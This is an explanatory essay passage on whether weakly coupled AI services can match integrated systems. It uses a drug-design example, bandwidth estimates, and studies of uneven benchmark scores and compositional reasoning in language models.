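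Machines can also copy skills. Every child has to learn elementary mathematics from the beginning, which takes humanity millions of person-years each year, whereas copying a skill from a trained AI system takes only a download. Corrections spread in the same way. If 1,000 cars are equally likely to be the first to make a certain mistake, and the developer fixes it in all of them as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever making it.

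A machine can also have more computing capacity than a brain. Drexler estimated how much computation a brain performs by comparing AI programs with the share of the brain that does similar work. For example, if a program does the work of 1% of the brain but uses only 0.1% of a computer's capacity, the whole computer could do about ten times as much as the brain. From such comparisons for vision, speech and translation, he concluded that a machine costing $150,000 in 2017 might exceed the brain's basic capacity. The estimate is uncertain because no program does exactly what a brain region does. It also covers only hardware, and even a fast enough computer would need the right software.

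Finally, copies of a model can work in parallel. One copy can operate on a patient while another designs a bridge, which a single person can't do. Stored skills also don't fade without practice, so a collection of services could stay up to date in thousands of professions.

None of this reduces the number of bits that two parts must exchange to solve a given problem, but machines can exchange them faster. The diary search that could take many hours at ten bits per second takes about a ten-thousandth of a second at ten billion bits per second. Even a channel that is narrow relative to the information two machines hold can carry far more than people could tell each other in a lifetime. The poor performance of human committees is therefore not a good guide to how much weakly coupled machines could achieve.

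Delays are harder to avoid when each message depends on the reply to the last. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so 1,000 such messages between data centres that far apart take at least 50 seconds. Within one building, the same 1,000 messages could take less than a thousandth of a second. Faster channels don't help if the specialists fail to ask for what they need, as the GPT-4.1 agents did. Copying a skill also copies its mistakes, so a thousand copies may all overlook the same thing.

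### Designing a drug with specialists

Drexler uses medical research to show how AI services could share a very broad task. Developing even one treatment requires many kinds of expertise, so he would have different AI systems run experiments, model biological processes and manage projects while people oversee the work. A simplified version of drug design shows where dividing the work is easy and where it isn't.

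| Step | Does it divide cleanly? |
|---|---|
| Score a million molecules for how well they bind to a protein | Yes, each score is independent |
| Choose a molecule that is effective, safe and soluble | No, the choice depends on all the scores |
| Improve the molecule | Only partly, because each change affects several properties |
| Look for unexpected dangers | No, nobody knows in advance which facts belong together |
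| Test the drug on patients | Yes, by hospital, but the treatment itself takes time |

The scoring is well suited to separate computers. If each molecule takes ten seconds, one computer needs 116 days to score a million, and 1,000 computers need less than three hours. Each computer has to report only the molecules that scored well.

Choosing among the best molecules is different. Suppose three specialists give four candidates the following scores out of ten, and a usable drug needs at least five from each specialist.

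| Candidate | Effectiveness | Safety | Solubility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If each specialist recommends only its top-scoring molecule, they name A, B and C, which are all unusable, and miss D, the only one that would work. The specialists can avoid this by sending all their scores. Three eight-bit scores for each of a million molecules come to 24 million bits. A person speaking at ten bits per second would need 28 days to send this, but a computer network can do it in a fraction of a second, so weak coupling fails here only if the designers make the messages too short.

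Improving the chosen molecule takes repeated exchanges. A change that makes it dissolve better may also make it bind less well, so the specialists have to score every new version before the chemist can decide what to change next. More specialists can explore more versions at once, but they can't make the second change to a molecule before seeing the results of the first.

Unexpected dangers are the hardest part of a problem to divide among specialists. For example, the allergy drug terfenadine could disturb the heart's rhythm at high concentrations, but this seemed to matter little because a liver enzyme normally broke down almost all of it. Some common medicines, including the antifungal ketoconazole, block that enzyme. Patients who took one of them with terfenadine could develop a dangerous heart rhythm, and terfenadine left the US market in the late 1990s.

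A heart specialist, a liver specialist and an expert on antifungal drugs could each have known one of these facts and seen no reason to mention it. As in the shelter puzzle, the facts are alarming only in combination. A service could check every proposed drug against every known effect on liver enzymes, but someone would first have to realise the check was needed. After terfenadine, drug developers had a reason to make it routine. Specialists can handle familiar kinds of combinations, and an integrated system has its clearest advantage when the combination is new.

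Drexler wants people to approve important steps, which would also slow the process down. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, guesses that such checks might delay a cure for cancer by hours or months compared with an agent working alone. Supervision causes this delay, so an integrated system would face it too if people insisted on checking its plans.

### Better, or only different?

A collection of services that designs drugs faster and more safely than any human team surpasses humans at that task and is not only organised differently. It is more reasonable to call a collection "only different" if it is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

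Suppose a group of specialists scores 95 on tasks that divide cleanly and 40 on tasks that need every skill at once, while a generalist scores 70 on both. The specialists have the higher average only if more than about 55% of the tasks divide cleanly. If faster channels between them raised their lower score to 75, they would have the higher average on any mixture of these tasks.

The abilities of today's AI systems are at least this uneven. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Two months later, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test of reading the time from pictures of clocks. People got about 89% right, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 13%. Newer models may have closed this gap, so the results show only how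 far apart two abilities could be at one time.

Failing at something easy does not make such systems narrow, since most people would score close to zero on the olympiad problems. But a model's best result is not a good measure of its general ability, as a person's might be. Someone who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly read a clock, because people usually learn to do that first, while AI systems learn in a different order.

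### Do benchmark scores have a general factor?

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation between models and had a correlation of 0.49 with model size.

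*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result. Across 29 models and 27 tasks, it found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores better than one did. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the number of factors depends partly on which tests and models researchers include. Many leaderboard entries are also modified versions of the same few models, so 1,232 entries provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

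Neither result shows that the models use one central ability for everything, because greater resources can improve unrelated abilities together. Companies with bigger budgets could build better translation programs and better chess programs, and the scores would then share a factor even if the two kinds of program had no code in common and never communicated.

Language models differ enormously in size and in how much text they learn from, so a general factor in their scores may largely reflect these differences. The general factor in human scores, g, is statistically similar but must have other causes, since people's brains don't differ in size a thousandfold.

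### What can an uneven profile reveal?

An uneven profile is also weak evidence of a modular design. The parts of a language model exchange information freely, yet its abilities are uneven. Some of this unevenness comes from training, because developers can easily check answers in mathematics and code and so have plenty of practice material. Some comes from the form of the input. In 2024, language models often miscounted the letters in "strawberry", partly because they received the word as one or a few tokens instead of ten letters. A more integrated model with the same tokens would have had the same problem.

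Tasks that combine things a system can already do are more informative. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, such as who won a tournament in the year someone was born. Even when a model could give both facts separately, it failed to combine them about 40% of the time, and larger models failed about as often.

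GPT-3 is a single transformer, yet this failure resembles one caused by weakly coupled parts. The models did better when they first wrote out the intermediate question and its answer, probably because a fact found in a late layer can't return to an earlier one unless the model writes it down. So even a system with high bandwidth between most of its parts can have too little where a particular task needs it.

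Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a system does badly because its parts are too weakly coupled or because of missing knowledge, poor training or an awkward input. They can test for weak coupling by letting the parts exchange more information while keeping the total amount of computation the same. If the system then does better on questions that combine facts, and its scores on the separate facts don't change, the narrow channel between the parts was holding it back.
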